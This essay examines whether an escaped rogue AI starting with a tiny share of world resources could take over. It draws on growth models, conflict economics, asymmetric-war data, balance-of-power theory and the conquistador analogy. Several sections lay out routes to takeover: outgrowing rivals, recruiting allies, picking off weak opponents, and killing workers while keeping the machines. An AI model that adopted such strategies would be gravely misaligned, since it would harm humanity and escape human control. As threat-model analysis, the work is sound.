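Writers who worry about "gradual disempowerment" go further and argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever wins it. Companies and governments would hand over work and then decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. People have influence partly because employers need their labour and states need their taxes and military service, so they would lose influence as those needs shrank. Patel raised a related worry with Besiroglu, that people might be outmatched and accept whatever meagre terms they could get without a war. Besiroglu answered that a peaceful process would be much less worrying,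 and that people could benefit by sharing in a much larger economy while AI came to determine more and more of what happens.

The economists' claim doesn't cover this case, because no rogue AI has gained power against everyone else's opposition. They could be entirely right about takeover, and people could still lose control in this other way. That loss of control would change who defends against a rogue AI, though, because many other AI systems would already run most things and have their own reasons to stop it.

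### How long catching up takes

In the small case, one system starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and has to grow. If s is its share, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is s / (1 − s), which is about one to a thousand at the start and one to one when it has half. Growing from the first ratio to the second takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the ratio doubles every four months, that takes about 40 months.

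A rogue AI doesn't need to reach a half share if it has other advantages. The table uses the strength ratio to calculate the share at which the two sides would be equally strong, and then how long the AI would take to grow to that share from 0.1 per cent. The advantages are hypothetical.

| Rogue AI's advantages | Share it needs | Doublings from 0.1% | At four months each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
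| None | 50% | 10 | 40 months | 10 years |
| Five times as effective | 17% | 7.6 | 31 months | 7.6 years |
| Five times as effective, a fifth of the world's resources against it, half of those out of action | 2% | 4.3 | 17 months | 4.3 years |
| Ten times as effective, a tenth of the world's resources against it, half of those out of action | 0.5% | 2.3 | 9 months | 2.3 years |

Advantages in a fight therefore shorten the wait considerably. Nine months is short only if nobody notices, and how soon anybody would notice is a separate question. A smaller start lengthens the wait. An AI that begins with 0.001 per cent needs 6.6 more doublings in every row, or about 27 more months at the faster rate.

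The AI's size relative to the rest of the world economy has to double every four months, which means growing eightfold in a year. The IMF's October forecast is that the world economy will grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). At 3.1 per cent, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, so its growth would have almost no effect on the relative growth of an AI that doubled every four months.

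But a world with an AI able to multiply its resources eightfold in a year would probably contain other AIs that could do something similar for their owners. If everyone else doubled once a year while the rogue AI doubled three times, the ratio would double only twice a year, and reaching half would take five years, not 40 months. If everyone else kept pace, the AI would never get there. Not everyone would, though. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, the IMF found, and 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of world growth, against 54 in April. Only a few rich countries and their companies would be able to grow as fast as a rogue AI, so the ratio should count them at their own growth rate and the other defenders at a much lower one.

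### When growth speeds up, size helps

The argument so far takes the difference in growth rates as given. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses where such a difference might come from. The essay is about countries, and its author calls it speculative, but the reasoning also applies to a rogue AI.

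In ordinary exponential growth, size makes no difference. If American output is eight times Britain's today and both economies grow at the same percentage rate, it will still be eight times Britain's in a hundred years. After AGI this might change. An economy could turn output into more workers by building chips and robots, and those workers would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. The essay models this with the equation

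Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the larger has doubled to 4, the smaller has reached 1.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. When the larger reaches 20, the smaller is at 1.8. Under this assumption output becomes infinite on a fixed date, which can't happen, so it could at most describe a period of growth before physical limits set in. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

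In this model, countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the biggest country doesn't necessarily outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

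In this model, accelerating growth favours whoever is already big, although people usually cite it as the reason a self-improving AI might outgrow everyone else. With 0.1 per cent of the world's output and the same technology as everyone else, a rogue AI would grow about a thousand times more slowly than a bloc made up of the rest. To grow faster than that bloc, it would need a k about a thousand times as large as theirs. It could grow as fast as the others by joining their bloc and trading, but then its share of world output would not rise, which is roughly Hanson's point about small parts of the world.

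Under exponential growth, even a modest alignment tax eventually lets Alice overtake Alpha. If Alice doubles three times a year and the tax holds Alpha to 2.25 doublings, Alice closes a hundredfold gap in about nine years. Under the accelerating model, the tax would have to cut Alpha's k by 99 per cent just for Alice to grow as fast as Alpha. Whether a small, unrestrained copy can overtake a large, careful company therefore depends heavily on which kind of growth AI brings, and nobody has seen an economy grow as the accelerating model describes.

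Copying makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest. The leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can imitate it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought regards this as the strongest objection to its own argument. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a chart of how performance rose with computing time, and Forethought argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train on the output of models they buy access to, and take apart the robots they buy. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It doubts that the United States would make one, because American companies compete to sell abroad.

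A majority bloc may also fail to form because its members fear being excluded later. If 51 people out of a hundred can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone who foresees this may prefer that nobody start. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the winning side together. An alliance of AIs with different aims would face this problem, since any of them might be excluded next. A rogue AI made up of copies with the same aims would face it much less.

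### One company, or one rogue AI

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, adjusted for quality. But it would still need physical capital to make steel and dig mines, so it would also have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before its monopoly ends.

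It can't buy that much, even at a trillion dollars a year, so it has to build machines that build more machines. In Forethought's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If its machines copy themselves once a month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. The author would bet against monthly doubling straight after AGI and has estimated that capital would double about once a year. At that rate nine doublings would take nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly and its government's permission throughout. In a later note, the author called fast doubling more plausible if AI has first greatly improved its own software.

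An escaped AI would have some advantages over such a company. It would have no shareholders, pay no attention to competition law and do only the business that helps it grow. Forethought thinks an ordinary company could keep its technology from spreading more easily than a country could, because companies are better coordinated, and a rogue AI might be better coordinated still.

But Alice has no monopoly. Alpha, the company that made Alice, still has its own copies and a hundred or more times as many chips to run them on. If those copies cooperate, they can probably discover anything Alice can, and sooner. Alice also starts with less capital. With $50 billion from selling its weights, it would need thirteen doublings to reach $400 trillion, while the company in the example would need fewer than nine. Alice also couldn't hide a fleet of factories that doubles every month for long, and the people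 around it could take it by force while it was still small.

Erdil made a related point to Patel, distinguishing the smallest set of factories from which an AI economy could grow on its own from the fastest way for it to grow. Besiroglu added that AI would do far better using existing supply chains and markets than setting up on an island. Patel replied that the East India Company also worked through the existing economy and relied on local labour, yet ended up ruling India. Trade therefore doesn't rule out conquest by a trading partner. But the Company ruled with the backing of a large state, and a rogue AI that relied on outside suppliers would have to keep them willing, or unaware, until it no longer needed them.

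### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The case for a rapid rise depends on the feedback in AI research that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. Forethought's later note relies on a burst of this feedback, called a software intelligence explosion because it would happen without new chips.

Besiroglu thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion is misleading. He compares it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and the growth came from all of these together. He also points out that the computing power behind the largest models grew one to ten billion times in about a decade, with a major new ability arriving roughly once per thousandfold increase. If progress needs chips on that scale, a system won't improve very much through better ideas alone.

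World output gives Besiroglu some support, since growth is forecast to slow from 3.5 per cent in 2025 to 3.1 per cent in 2026. IMF economists credit the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, The Korea Times reports, but a boom in AI spending doesn't show that AI is improving itself. Growth figures are weak evidence either way, because AI laboratories are such a small part of the world economy that their research could speed up several times over without showing in the total. Even if AI did most of the work inside a laboratory, that wouldn't settle the matter, because a laboratory whose AI writes all the code may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

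Whether a rogue AI with few chips could outgrow its rivals depends partly on how much AI research relies on chips. If research needs many chips, the laboratories and cloud companies that own or rent millions of them will improve their systems faster than a rogue AI running on 20,000. If research mainly needs ideas, the rogue AI could improve quickly, but so could the company it escaped from, which has the same model and many more copies running. The rogue AI would then get ahead only if the company held its own copies back, for instance because it no longer trusted them, and no other laboratory was close behind.

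## Whether the side with more resources wins

A rogue AI that failed to outgrow the rest of the world would still have a chance if small sides often beat large ones. Under the rule used so far, the rogue AI wins if the strength ratio is above 1 and loses if it is below 1. Real conflicts are less predictable, and economists who study them use a formula that gives the weaker side some chance of winning.

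### From strength to the chance of winning

Economists call the formula a contest success function. It turns the effort that each side puts into a contest into that side's chance of winning. Gordon Tullock, an economist, introduced the usual version to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a prize, such as a government licence, instead of producing something. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. If r is the strength ratio, the rogue AI's chance of winning is

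chance of winning = r^m / (1 + r^m)

The exponent m, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter", says how decisive an advantage is.

If a rogue AI has 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and gets ten times as much out of each unit as its opponents do, its strength ratio r is about 0.01. Its chance of winning is r^m / (1 + r^m), which is about 9 per cent if m is 0.5, about 1 per cent if m is 1, and about one in ten thousand if m is 2.

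| Strength ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |

The economists' second premise, that the side with more resources wins, is always true only if m is infinite. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations, a 1916 model of combat, are equivalent to this extreme case, because the larger force always wins in them after adjusting for fighting skill. For an AI this weak, the premise is safe enough if m is 2 but not if m is 0.5. The difference matters to people who expect many rogue AIs, because ten separate attempts with a 9 per cent chance each would give a 61 per cent chance of at least one success, if the defenders learned nothing from earlier attempts.

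The value of m depends mostly on how much luck can affect a conflict. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a model in which each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. When the random factor hardly varies, m is high. When it varies widely, m is low, and as m nears zero the outcome approaches a coin toss. One way to picture m = 1 is that each unit of resources gives a side one attempt of random quality, and the side with the single best attempt wins. A conflict decided by who first found one brilliant plan would look like this, and the AI in the example would have a 1 in 101 chance of winning.

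That suggests m should be low for a single surprise attack, which leaves a lot to chance, and higher for a long struggle, where luck has time to even out over many separate engagements. Lasting control would be a long struggle. Suppose m is 0.5, and that after winning once at 9 per cent the AI had to win twice more at the same odds because the defenders kept coming back. Its chance of winning all three would be less than one in a thousand. This means an AI can't rely on luck for long, though its odds would improve if it used the first victory to take resources from the losers.

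The formula also leaves out stalemate. Jia and Skaperdas describe an extension in which a side wins only if it beats the other by a clear margin. In one version, two equal sides each win a third of the time and draw the other third. An AI five times as strong as everyone else combined would win 71 per cent of the time, instead of 83 per cent under the original formula. A draw would be tolerable for the defenders, because nobody ends up ruling them, but a failure for a rogue AI that wants control.

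Hirshleifer himself doubted that the ratio formula fits every conflict. He thought it suited an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons don't wear out. Where there are refuges, where information is poor, or where the winner gets tired or distracted, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under that formula, a side that does nothing still keeps something. An AI takeover seems closer to this second kind of conflict, because eight billion people would have many places to hide and the AI could hide on the internet.

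### What happened in wars between unequal sides

Nobody can measure m for a conflict between an AI and the world, and Jia and Skaperdas found very little work that estimates such formulas even for ordinary wars. Historical records show how often the stronger side has won, but that rate depends on how one measures strength.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, compared ways of measuring national power. The usual gross measures add up a country's output, soldiers or spending. Beckley argued that they overstate the power of poor, populous countries, which use much of what they produce to feed, police and protect their own people. He proposed measuring net resources instead, and as a rough proxy he multiplied a country's output by its output per person. If two countries produce the same amount but one has ten times the population, the more populous country scores a tenth as high. The net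 measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two hundred years more accurately than the gross measures did. It helps to explain how nineteenth-century China lost to Britain despite having the larger economy.

This supports the economists, since resources predict winners when counted sensibly. But counting them this way also raises the rogue AI's share, because an AI has no population to feed. If the rest of the world could devote only a fifth of its output to a conflict and the AI could devote all of its output, an AI with 0.1 per cent of the world's output would fight as though it had 0.5 per cent, which is still very little.

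The best-known study of lopsided wars is by Ivan Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book of 2005. He counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, each with at least a thousand battle deaths a year, in which one side was much stronger than the other. He measured strength as population multiplied by armed forces, and required a gap of about ten to one. Because great powers have commitments elsewhere, he then halved the stronger side's figure, which leaves a gap of at least five to one. The strong side won 71.5 per cent of the wars and the weak side 28.5 per cent. The weak side's record improved over time:

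| Period | Wars | Won by the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

His ten-to-one measure multiplies population by soldiers, so a country with a little over three times as many of each already qualifies. Weak sides won about 0.4 wars for every one they lost, which implies that m was about 0.4 if the true gap in strength was ten to one, and about 0.8 if it was closer to three to one. For the AI with a strength ratio of 0.01, those values give a chance of winning of 14 and 2.5 per cent respectively. These figures are crude. Many of the gaps were much wider than the minimum, which would make m lower still. In the other direction, a weak country that expects to lose may give in, and then there is no war to count. Hirshleifer works through a case in which one party values the prize at 400 and the other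 at 100. The second does best by not fighting at all, and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize.

The weak sides that won wars mostly didn't win what a rogue AI would want. If they had, the record would give the pessimists more than a small chance of being right. North Vietnam outlasted the United States but never governed it, and the Afghan mujahideen never ruled the Soviet Union. Weak sides in such wars usually win by denying control to the stronger side until it withdraws. The guerrilla strategy that Arreguin-Toft describes avoids direct battle and wears down the opponent's will to fight.

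He explains the upsets by a mismatch of strategies. When both sides fight directly, or both fight indirectly, the strong side gets the full benefit of its advantage. When one fights directly and the other indirectly, the strong side can't use its power effectively. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a critical note on the book, reports that weak sides won 23.2 per cent of the 151 wars in which the approaches matched, and 63.6 per cent of the 22 in which they did not. The difference is large, but 22 wars is a small sample. Also, 35 of the 49 weak-side victories in these two groups came in wars where, on his theory, the strong side should have had the advantage. According to the same note, weak sides have also become more successful in wars where the approaches matched, winning 7 per cent in 1800–1849 and 32 per cent in 1950–2003, so something besides strategy must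 be contributing.

The note favours will as the explanation for why weaker sides win. Arreguin-Toft concedes that the Vietnamese communists were losing militarily by 1969 and held on until the Americans gave up. In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack explained this by what each side stood to lose, since the weak side was fighting to survive and the strong side was not. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, lists a third explanation, by Gil Merom, that democracies lose such wars because they are sensitive to casualties.

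This supports the economists' claim about lasting control, with one serious reservation. A rogue AI that tried to rule the world from a small base would be an occupier, and several billion people would have everything at stake. They could hide, sabotage and wait, and occupiers far richer than any escaped AI have given up against much smaller populations. But those occupiers gave up because they had voters, casualties and a home to return to, and an AI might have none of these. Arreguin-Toft's category of indirect attack also includes what he calls barbarism, the deliberate targeting of civilians, which he thinks tends to succeed against guerrillas. The Soviet Union used it in Afghanistan and still withdrew. An occupier that had no home to withdraw to and didn't mind how many people it killed would be harder to defeat than any in the data.

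The record also favors a rogue AI that only wants to survive. Like a guerrilla force, it could avoid battle, scatter its copies and stay at large for years. That would be a serious problem for everyone else, but it would not be a takeover.

### Whether the larger side can copy the smaller

A rogue AI might know tricks that no guerrilla does, so human wars may be a poor guide to how it would fare against a larger side. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a general reason to think that such tricks would not matter in the long run. Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not want what people want, control 1 per cent of the resources, while people control the other 99 per cent and have AI systems that work for them. If the unaligned AIs gained influence over the future by owning factories or settling space, for example, any group of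 people with similar resources could use the same sort of plan. People should therefore keep roughly the share they started with.

The name "strategy-stealing assumption" comes from game theory, where a player who could copy an opponent's winning strategy can't be at a disadvantage. Under this assumption, effectiveness in the strength ratio settles at about 1, because nobody can keep a good method to themselves. Hanson's point about leaky information leads to the same result, but Hanson is describing how innovation has usually gone, while Christiano is asking what would have to be true for the majority to be safe.

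Christiano did not think the assumption was simply correct, and most of his essay is about how it might fail. Most directly, people might not have AI systems that work as well for them as the rogue AI works for itself. If people can't trust their best systems, they have to do without them or limit their use, and the 99 per cent gives them much less of an advantage than it seems to. An AI may also be able to talk people out of their goals, while people may have no way of doing the same to the AI. Nor is conflict always over a fixed prize. A party that cares less about destruction can threaten to cause it, and making the same threat doesn't help a party with more to lose. People also need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures, and keeping themselves alive uses resources that an AI could put into the struggle.

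These failures differ in how much they weaken the economists' argument. The first would be the most damaging, because it would affect all of the defenders' AI at once. The last requires a fixed amount of resources, which a world with 99 per cent of the total can supply unless the attack is aimed at human bodies. Timing is a further problem. Defenders can copy a strategy only after seeing it, and if a plan succeeds in a single stroke, they have no later chance to use the copy. The assumption therefore describes decades of competition much better than it describes a surprise attack.

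Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, discusses the surprise attack in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects very capable AI to arrive first as a range of services, each doing a bounded job such as designing a component or finding a software flaw, before anyone builds a general agent with its own aims. People could use those services to strengthen their defences while nobody was yet trying to stop them. Drexler concludes that a world prepared in this way, with large security resources run by equally advanced AI, need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent that appeared later.

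The defending AI systems only need to be good at narrow tasks, not wise or well-intentioned, so the argument is less fragile than ones that need a perfectly trustworthy AI guardian. But it depends on defenders preparing before an attack, and companies and governments are often slow to pay for defences that early. Since 2019, AI developers have also put a great deal of effort into general agents, which are arriving alongside the specialised services. The world Drexler describes is therefore possible, but it is not the default outcome.

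### How far skill can replace size

Pessimists think that all of this underestimates effectiveness. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that once the gap in ability is wide enough, numbers stop mattering, because the weaker side loses to methods it doesn't understand. It can neither guard against them beforehand nor copy them afterwards, and adding more people who don't understand them doesn't help. On this view e is in the thousands or beyond, so it hardly matters whether the AI has 0.1 or 1 per cent of the world's resources.

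Some evidence from battles suggests that skill matters more than size. Jia and Skaperdas report a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles fought between 1600 and 1989, which used military historians' scores of each side on qualities such as leadership and morale. Raising the ratio of the attacker's forces to the defender's by one, from 2:1 to 3:1 for example, added about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. Superior leadership added 45 points, morale 27, intelligence 26 and surprise 14. Superior technology made no reliable difference. A clever AI might be good at leadership, intelligence and surprise.

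The historians knew who had won when they scored leadership, however, which could have biased them toward the winning side. Other researchers think that this bias was mild. The database also covers short engagements, most lasting no more than a day, and the side with better generals can win many of those and still lose the war. Rotte and Schmidt themselves concluded that superior numbers remained crucial through four centuries of changing weapons.

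The capability argument doesn't show that an AI that is better at thinking would be better at everything a takeover requires. Effectiveness is a sort of average over many jobs, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, designing machines, moving materials and guarding what one has taken. An AI might be a thousand times better than people at breaking into computers and no better at moving materials. If every job is necessary, the slowest one limits the whole. Even perfect play has limits. In chess, a player left with a bare king can't win. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we don't know which material limits are real, any more than people in 1800 knew what electricity could do. That is a fair reason to be uncertain about e, but it doesn't show that e is huge. The AI's advantage also depends on whom it faces. A thousandfold advantage over unaided humans is easy to imagine, but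 the same advantage over defenders with AI systems only a few months behind would require something like the local explosion that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about.

Carl Shulman, who wrote the estimate of an escaped AI's value with Xu, has emphasised that destroying things is far cheaper than making them. A weapon that can kill a great many people may cost a tiny fraction of what it would take to protect them all. A side that produces far less than its opponent might therefore still do enormous damage, or get its way by threatening to. This is the strongest reason to doubt that resources settle conflicts, and unlike the argument from superior intelligence, it doesn't depend on unknown science.

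Being able to destroy a lot with few resources does not necessarily give an AI control. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and everyone else has 99. To become the stronger side through destruction alone, it would have to destroy more than 98 of the 99 units, lose nothing itself, and then survive in what was left. Threats take fewer resources, but historically they have worked better for protection than for conquest. North Korea's nuclear weapons make other countries very reluctant to invade it, but they haven't enabled it to govern South Korea. Defenders can also do a lot of damage with few resources, and data centres are vulnerable because they are large and need a great deal of electricity.

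The economists' argument is weakest against an attack that kills people and leaves their machines standing. An AI that could run the machines would then take over the defenders' resources. It is uncertain whether an AI could do this, because factories and power stations still need people to repair them. The more of that work robots can do, the less an AI would lose by killing the workforce, so this objection gets stronger as automation spreads.

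### Taking from the weak first

A rogue AI might also avoid competing with everyone at once by taking on its opponents one at a time. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He begins with a "jungle economy", an idea of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which nobody trades and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. The AI starts with no power and has to spend a certain amount of resources to reach each level of it. Reaching a level lets the AI take the resources of everybody below it.

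The AI must therefore take from the weak before it is strong enough to take from the strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four people own 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, from weakest to strongest, and that an AI that starts with nothing can rob the weakest without spending anything. It must spend 8 units in total to become strong enough to rob the second person, 25 to rob the third and 50 to rob the fourth. Robbing the first person gives it 10 units, enough to rob the second. It has then taken 30 in all, enough to rob the third, and then 60, enough to rob the fourth, so it ends up with everything. Gans's general condition is that at every level the next person's resources must be worth more than the extra power needed to take them.

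If the same four people instead have 1, 4, 15 and 80 units, the AI takes 1 unit from the weakest and then gets stuck, because it needs 8 to go further. In this model, a world where the weak own almost nothing is harder to conquer, because taking what they have doesn't give the AI enough to take on anyone stronger. A real AI could earn the other 7 units or persuade somebody to hand them over, which Gans notes is how philosophers who worry about AI usually imagine the early steps.

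The model supports the pessimists, because in it an AI can take everything without ever being stronger than everyone combined, as long as it is always stronger than its next victim. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions that using power uses up no resources and that nobody can form a coalition. If the second, third and fourth people had joined forces as soon as the AI robbed the first, the AI would have had 10 units against the three of them combined. Gans took both assumptions from the original jungle model and does not defend them as descriptions of the world. The model is most useful for showing that the economists' claim fails if the victims don't combine.

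Gans's main result is more reassuring but less convincing. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs. One that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than its creator and take its creator's resources, so a sensible AI would never switch it on, for the same reason that people worry about switching on AIs. Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can grow more powerful and keep its goals, and he warns that the paper is not a call for complacency. The result also matters less for an AI already trained to be good at hacking, planning and negotiation, since it might not need to build anything new before it starts trying to gain power.

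### What a tenfold advantage buys

Skill, the ease of destroying things and a careful choice of victims can all count as a higher e in the strength ratio. If e is 10, and everyone else still opposes the AI with all their resources working, the share of the world's resources it needs to match them falls from 50 per cent to 1/11, about 9 per cent. Nine per cent of world output is still about $11 trillion a year. An AI with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources would need to be about a thousand times as effective as its opponents to match them.

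A 9 per cent share looks much closer when measured in computing power, since OpenAI alone was already using more than that by the end of 2025. A rogue AI that held all the chips OpenAI uses would have the share it needed if it were also ten times as effective per chip as everyone else. It might have that advantage over people without AI, but it is hard to see how it would have it over Google or Anthropic, which run models about as good on other chips.

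## Whether the rest of the world would act together

Google and Anthropic could match a rogue AI only if they fought it, and the same is true of the armies, banks and every other AI system that the economists put on the defending side. The strength ratio includes this condition as participation, a, which is 1 or close to it in the economists' claim.

### Who pays for the defence

Stopping a rogue AI would benefit everybody, including people who did nothing to help. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that if a group can't keep a benefit from members who haven't contributed, each member gains by leaving the work to the others, and the group may end up with much less of the benefit than its members want.

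Suppose the world has a hundred equal countries, and a takeover would cost each of them 50 years of output. Suppose also that whenever a country spends one year's output on defence, the chance of a takeover falls by one percentage point. That reduction is worth half a year's output to each of the hundred countries, including the one that pays. The world gets back fifty times what the country spent, but the country itself gets back only half, so a government that considered only its own people would wait for another country to pay.

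Olson thought that small groups are better at acting together, and so are groups with one very large member. A country ten times as large as the others would lose ten times as much in a takeover, so it would get back five times whatever it spent, and it would pay even if nobody else did. This favours the defenders, because a few owners hold most of the resources that would matter. Three countries account for half of the world's military spending, and five companies own about 70 per cent of its AI computing power. A dozen or so decisions might therefore settle most of the matter. But several of the people making them would be rivals. The United States and China might each hold forces back in case the other took advantage, or hope that the AI would do more damage to the other.

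The restraints that Hanson relies on (law, competition, social norms and politics) don't need anyone in command. In Olson's terms, they work because they reward whoever does the restraining. Someone who sues a company can win damages, and a competitor picks up the customers who leave. A rogue AI would face some of these restraints. Even if they didn't care about stopping a takeover, a cloud company would remove an intruder from its machines so it could rent out the chips, and a bank would try to recover money the AI had stolen.

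But a company's reward for restraining an AI depends on how much the AI harms that company, and that harm may be tiny compared with the danger to everybody. If one cloud company turned away a paying rogue AI on suspicion, a less careful one could take the revenue. So Hanson's restraints should work well against an AI that steals what it needs but much less well against one that buys it.

### Whether rivals unite against a would-be ruler

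States have faced a similar problem whenever one of them looked strong enough to conquer the rest. Many scholars of international relations expect the others to unite, since each has reason to fear being next. Kenneth Waltz, who gave this balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form, wrote that "hegemony", or one state's dominance over the others, "leads to balance" and had done so through all the centuries we can contemplate. If Waltz was right, the free-rider problem is much less serious than Olson's logic suggests, and a rogue AI that seemed likely to win would provoke a coalition against it.

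Most of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, so European history can't show that the theory works elsewhere. Their eight case studies from other times and places cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise and constitution of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. For each, they asked whether states usually joined together to resist a threat of domination, and whether a balance of power was normal.

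*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports that its eight cases don't fit any theory on which groups of states tend towards balance. Sometimes the threatened states combined, and sometimes one state came to dominate. The same team concluded elsewhere that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power "does not survive contact with ...".

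Balancing failed most strikingly in ancient China, where several large states competed for centuries and then one, Qin, conquered all the others by 221 BCE. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, accepts that balancing and the rising cost of expansion hold conquerors back. But she argues that a conqueror can overcome both by making separate deals that divide its opponents, by being ruthless, and by reforming itself to get more out of its own people. Nothing about a rogue AI would rule out any of these methods, and it might find ruthlessness easier than a king did.

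*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist's Duck of Minerva blog post about his review of four books on the subject, argues that the strong versions of the theory don't fit the evidence, though there is a case for a weak one. On the weak version, states care a great deal about their relative power and often push back against a stronger neighbour, but a balance doesn't necessarily result.

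This means that a in the economists' argument is neither reliably high nor reliably low. The would-be rulers in the historical cases were also better placed than a rogue AI would be. Qin and Assyria had territory, armies and taxpayers before they threatened everyone else, and their neighbours could often buy peace by paying tribute. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, either. On the other hand, the neighbours of Qin and Assyria knew where the threat was and roughly what it wanted, while the opponents of a rogue AI might not.

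### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo thinks that the economists misunderstand how conquest works. He set out his reasons in a 2020 essay and summarised them in a short talk that June. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes the usual picture, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very little money, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean in about six years.

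None of the conquerors had godlike technology. Kokotajlo notes that their guns took about two minutes to reload, that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the expedition came close to being wiped out several times. From a list of what the conquerors had and what they faced, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires about ten thousand times their size.

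Kokotajlo's explanation is that military conquest is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror can start small, beat one rival, and use that rival's soldiers as allies against the next. Rivals may even join him without a fight. Kokotajlo writes that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army while he was still fighting the Aztecs, and that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring peoples immediately afterwards.

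Historians and archaeologists confirm the importance of the native allies and reject the picture of a tiny force beating an empire. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztecs a blatant falsehood. The Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had held out against the Aztec empire for decades, fought Cortés when he entered their territory in September 1519, then joined him. They gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of Aztec tactics, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Carballo draws on the historian Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review of that book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war among natives.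 Restall goes further in a later book, which Kirkus Reviews summarises as arguing that the conquerors of the Aztec capital were less the Spanish than the leaders of native peoples who had been waiting for a chance to rise against Montezuma.

These corrections partly support the economists. If the Spaniards were 2 per cent of their own army, it was fifty times as large as the Spanish force, and Kokotajlo's ratio of ten thousand to one compares the wrong things. The winning side started small and grew large, mostly with people who weren't Spanish. This fits the premise that the side with more resources wins, but it undermines the inference that somebody who starts with very little must lose.

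Recruiting opponents is also more efficient than keeping them out of the fight, because each recruit strengthens one side and weakens the other, just as theft closes a gap faster than growth does. Suppose a rogue AI has 1 unit of the world's resources and everybody else has 99. To make the sides equal, it would have to persuade the holders of 98 units to stay neutral, or the holders of 49 to switch sides. An offer to one ally also avoids Olson's problem. The Tlaxcaltecs would get the benefit of an Aztec defeat themselves, whereas a defender of the whole system would have had to share it.

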